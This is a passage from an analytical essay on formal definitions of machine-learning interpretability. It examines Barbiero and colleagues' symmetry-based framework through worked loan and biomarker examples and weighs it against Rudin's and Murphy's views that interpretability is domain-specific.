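Izza and colleagues conclude that trees shouldn't count as interpretable if interpretability means having succinct explanations. A loan officer can still trace an applicant's path and get the right decision, so the tree remains simulatable one case at a time, but she can't read the shortest reason directly off the path. The lender could run a program to trim the path before writing to the applicant. The trimmed reason would be exact, but it would come from a separate method applied after training, an approach people usually associate with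 black boxes.

### Adding the person to the definition

Other researchers leave the blank for a person. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* defines a model as interpretable to a user if two ways of reaching an answer always agree:

$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

Here $m$ is the model, $h$ is the user's own way of predicting and $\tau$ translates the model's terms into the user's. Suppose a database stores "more than three late payments" as $x_7 = 1$ and a refusal as 1. We can run the model on the stored values and translate its output into "refuse", or we can translate the stored values into words and let a loan officer predict the decision. If the two results agree for every possible applicant, the model has *inference equivariance* for that officer.

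This definition is close to Lipton's simulatability, but it doesn't require the person to finish in a reasonable time. It also allows for degrees of interpretability. If a model has 32 possible inputs and the officer correctly predicts its output for 28 of them, the model is partly interpretable to her.

The paper concludes that any function is interpretable in principle, because someone might eventually find a translation and a prediction method that work, as scientists do for natural phenomena. This may encourage researchers, but it is awkward for the definition, which excludes nothing until someone limits what $h$ can be.

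Checking every input is also infeasible except for small models. Even the 10 by 10 black-and-white image described earlier has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) possible versions. If ten yes-no concepts carried all the information that mattered for the prediction, only 1,024 combinations would need checking. According to the paper's main theorem, a complete check can be shorter than the full list of inputs only if such a smaller set of variables exists and the translation preserves their meaning.

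A user can pass the test of predicting a model's output without knowing anything about the model. A good birdwatcher will agree with an accurate bird classifier on nearly every photo, even if she has no idea how it works. Barbiero and colleagues accept that predicting the output is necessary but not enough, and they propose four conditions. They call them *symmetries*, a term for changes that leave something else the same, as rotating a circle doesn't alter its shape.

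- *Inference equivariance* is the condition above, that the user can predict the output.
- *Information invariance* means that the model could replace its raw input with a few variables and lose nothing relevant to the task. For a bird, the exact brightness of each pixel can go, but the colour of the wing has to stay.
- *Concept-closure invariance* means that the model's words cover the same objects as the user's. Translating "black" into French as "noir" preserves the set of black objects, while translating it as "un" doesn't.
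- *Structural invariance* means that the model has a form the user can reason about. If she can reason only about straight lines, the model has to be linear.

Barbiero and colleagues count a model as interpretable to a user only if it meets all four conditions. The definition settles some cases that examples leave open. A decision tree that takes pixels as inputs fails the third condition, however few leaves it has, because a pixel isn't a concept that anyone uses. A concept model fails the fourth if an unconstrained network computes its prediction from the concepts.

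### A student, a researcher and two biomarkers

Structural invariance makes the verdict depend on who is asking. Barbiero and colleagues illustrate this with a function called *exclusive or* (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The disease that occurs when exactly one of two biomarkers is high follows this pattern. Their model gives the probability of a positive outcome as

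$$P(Y = 1) = \sigma\big(\alpha(x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2) + \beta\big)$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 if the marker is high and 0 if it isn't, and $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are free, and 4 and −2 will do as an example. If one marker is high, the bracket equals 1, the log-odds are 4 − 2 = 2 and the probability is 88%. If neither or both are high, the bracket equals 0, the log-odds are −2 and the probability is 12%.

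The student in their example can think only in terms of logistic regression, which adds a fixed amount to the log-odds for each marker:

$$\sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b)$$

She needs $b = -2$ to match the model when neither marker is high, and $w_1 = w_2 = 4$ to match it when only one is high. These values fix her log-odds at 4 + 4 − 2 = 6 when both are high.

The researcher can also think in terms of lines with a bend in them, which gives her one more term:

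$$\sigma\big(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b + k \cdot \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)\big)$$

The new term is zero unless both markers are high. If she sets $k = -8$ and keeps the student's other values, the log-odds for two high markers are 4 + 4 − 8 − 2 = −2, as in the model.

| Markers high | Model | Student | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| First only | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Second only | 88% | 88% | 88% |
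| Both | 12% | 99.8% | 12% |

The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student. The mathematics is sound, but the student isn't very realistic. A real student could memorise the four rows, or learn the sentence "the disease is likely if exactly one marker is high", in less than a minute. The student in the example fails only because the example stipulates that she can only add up separate effects. Halford's academics coped with interactions among three variables, so at least some people aren't limited in this way.

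If someone taught the student that one sentence, the model would become interpretable to her without being changed. This is reasonable, since an experienced doctor can also follow models that an administrator can't. But it means that whether a model is interpretable depends on how a person thinks, which somebody has to discover by experiment. Barbiero and colleagues don't explain how to do that.

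### The Standard Interpretable Model

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, develop the idea into a procedure for designing models. The designer states premises about what the user needs and rewrites each premise as a symmetry. She then turns each symmetry into a constraint and measures how badly a model violates it. Finally, she either adds the violations to the training objective as penalties or builds the constraints into the model's architecture. In the paper's experiments, symmetries enforced by penalties held only approximately, and only on data like the training data, while those built into the architecture held for every input.

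The paper applies this to a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, and uses three symmetries instead of four. The first concerns the meaning of concepts. If a person judges one picture to be redder than another, the model must rank them the same way, although its scores can be on any scale. The researchers made copies of one image with increasing amounts of red and tested three models that handle both images and text. The models often ranked the copies in the wrong order. Two of them sometimes changed their answer when the same two pictures swapped places.

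The second symmetry requires that the prediction change only when some concept changes. The researchers score violations from 0 to 1. When a language model wrote out its reasoning along with its answer, the score was above 0.8, so the prediction depended mostly on something other than the written reasoning. Guide Labs' language model scored below 0.1 once the researchers included about 500 of its roughly 33,000 supervised concepts. But a person couldn't keep track of 500 concepts, and restricting the model to the 16 most active ones made its predictions worse.

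The third symmetry concerns the form of the model. The paper describes each form by a transformation that leaves it unchanged. A straight line, for example, stays the same if we replace each value with the average of the values on either side. For $f(c) = c$, the value at 3 is 3, and the average of the values at 2 and 4 is also 3. For $f(c) = c^2$, the value at 3 is 9, but the average of the values at 2 and 4, which are 4 and 16, is 10. A user who can reason only about straight lines can therefore use the first function but not the second.

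The paper's boldest claim is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is only an artefact of how people design models. The evidence comes from small language models trained on children's stories. A version that predicted words from concepts alone had more than ten times the *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of an ordinary model. The researchers closed most of the gap by adding a *residual*, a second component that can use any information in the input, and training it so that it couldn't affect the part that runs on concepts.

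With the residual switched on, however, the output can change while every concept stays the same, which violates the second symmetry. The paper still attributes that symmetry to the combined model, presumably because switching the residual off recovers the part that runs on concepts. But doing so returns perplexity to roughly the level of the concept-only version, so the model can't be accurate and fully interpretable at the same time. The formal definition didn't prevent a dispute over whether the model is interpretable, because someone still had to decide which part of the system it applied to.

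### Whether this refutes domain-specificity

Barbiero and colleagues present their definitions as an answer to Murphy, who wrote in a 2023 book that there is "no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability, and there never will be". Barbiero and colleagues say people reach this view because researchers keep adding to a list of desirable properties, such as simplicity and stability, and notice that the right ones depend on the user and the task. They reply that a few general principles are enough to derive these properties. Three of their four symmetries refer explicitly to a human user, so they think the definition can be universal and still allow for differences between users.

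If the derivations worked, they would also count against Rudin's view that interpretability is domain-specific, because sparsity and monotonicity would follow from a general theory and nobody would need to choose them field by field. Barbiero and colleagues do say that such properties "are not first principles", and that designers choose them to match the user's mental models. But the paper describes those mental models by properties such as linearity, sparsity and monotonicity, and takes them as given. We can conclude that the model a doctor uses should be monotone, for example, only if we first assume that she can reason only about monotone functions.

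*The Standard Interpretable Model* makes the circularity easier to see because it writes out the derivation of sparsity. The designer assumes that shifting a certain concept must not change the output, then derives a model that ignores that concept. A lender could derive a model that ignores the size of the loan this way, but only after deciding that loan size shouldn't matter.

Monotonicity fits the same scheme, although the paper doesn't work through it. A curve that never falls stays the same if we replace each value with the highest value so far. The sequence 2, 5, 4, 6 becomes 2, 5, 5, 6, so it isn't monotone. This test defines monotonicity exactly, but it doesn't explain why a lender should require it for late payments and not for age. According to the paper, transformations like these can characterise any family of functions. The theory can therefore accommodate every possible model,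 much as inference equivariance does when nobody limits what the user can be.

Information invariance gives sparsity some independent support. If 480 of a lender's 500 features add no information about default once the other 20 are known, dropping them loses nothing, whoever the user is. But this argument covers only features that add nothing, so it doesn't explain why a hospital might drop a useful feature so that nurses can memorise the score.

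Barbiero and colleagues come close to Rudin's position when they write that monotonicity is a critical requirement in medical risk scoring, and that unconstrained deep networks are therefore not interpretable in that domain. This requirement seems to come from medicine rather than from the limits of human reasoning. A doctor can easily follow a curve that shows risk falling as a patient gets sicker, but she objects to it because she thinks it is wrong.

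So the theory restates the first part of Rudin's thesis, that the useful constraints differ from field to field. It is a stronger objection to the second part, that no single definition can cover every field. The definition "a model is interpretable if its concepts and its form match those of its user" can hold for judges, doctors and physicists, just as "safe" can mean the same thing for bridges and medicines. If Murphy meant that no definition could have the same form everywhere, this is a reasonable reply. If he meant that no formula could determine whether a model is interpretable without information about the user, Barbiero and colleagues agree with him, because their definition requires that information.

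*The Standard Interpretable Model* is more open about this. It compares changing its premises to changing Euclid's postulates, which produces a different but consistent geometry. It also rejects sparsity as a universal requirement, quoting Rudin in support, and acknowledges uncertainty about whether its symmetries cover everything that matters. The list went from four symmetries to three within a few months, which suggests that it isn't settled, although part of the change may come from how the symmetries were divided.

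The paper sensibly separates choosing the premises, which requires studies of users, from checking whether a model meets them, which is a matter of calculation or proof. This would make it harder for a vendor to find some sense in which its product is interpretable, provided that someone else chose the premises, since the vendor might assume a user who is comfortable with 500 concepts.

Before choosing a family of models, a lender could run an experiment to learn what its own users can understand. It might teach loan officers several tiny models, such as a sum of points, a sum with one exception and a short tree, all using invented features, and ask them to predict each model's decisions on new cases. The exception could work like the biomarkers, with either of two warning signs alone leading to refusal but both together leading to approval. An officer who only adds up points would predict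 a refusal when both signs are present. If nearly all the officers correctly predicted an approval, the lender would have evidence that they can understand a model with terms for pairs of features.
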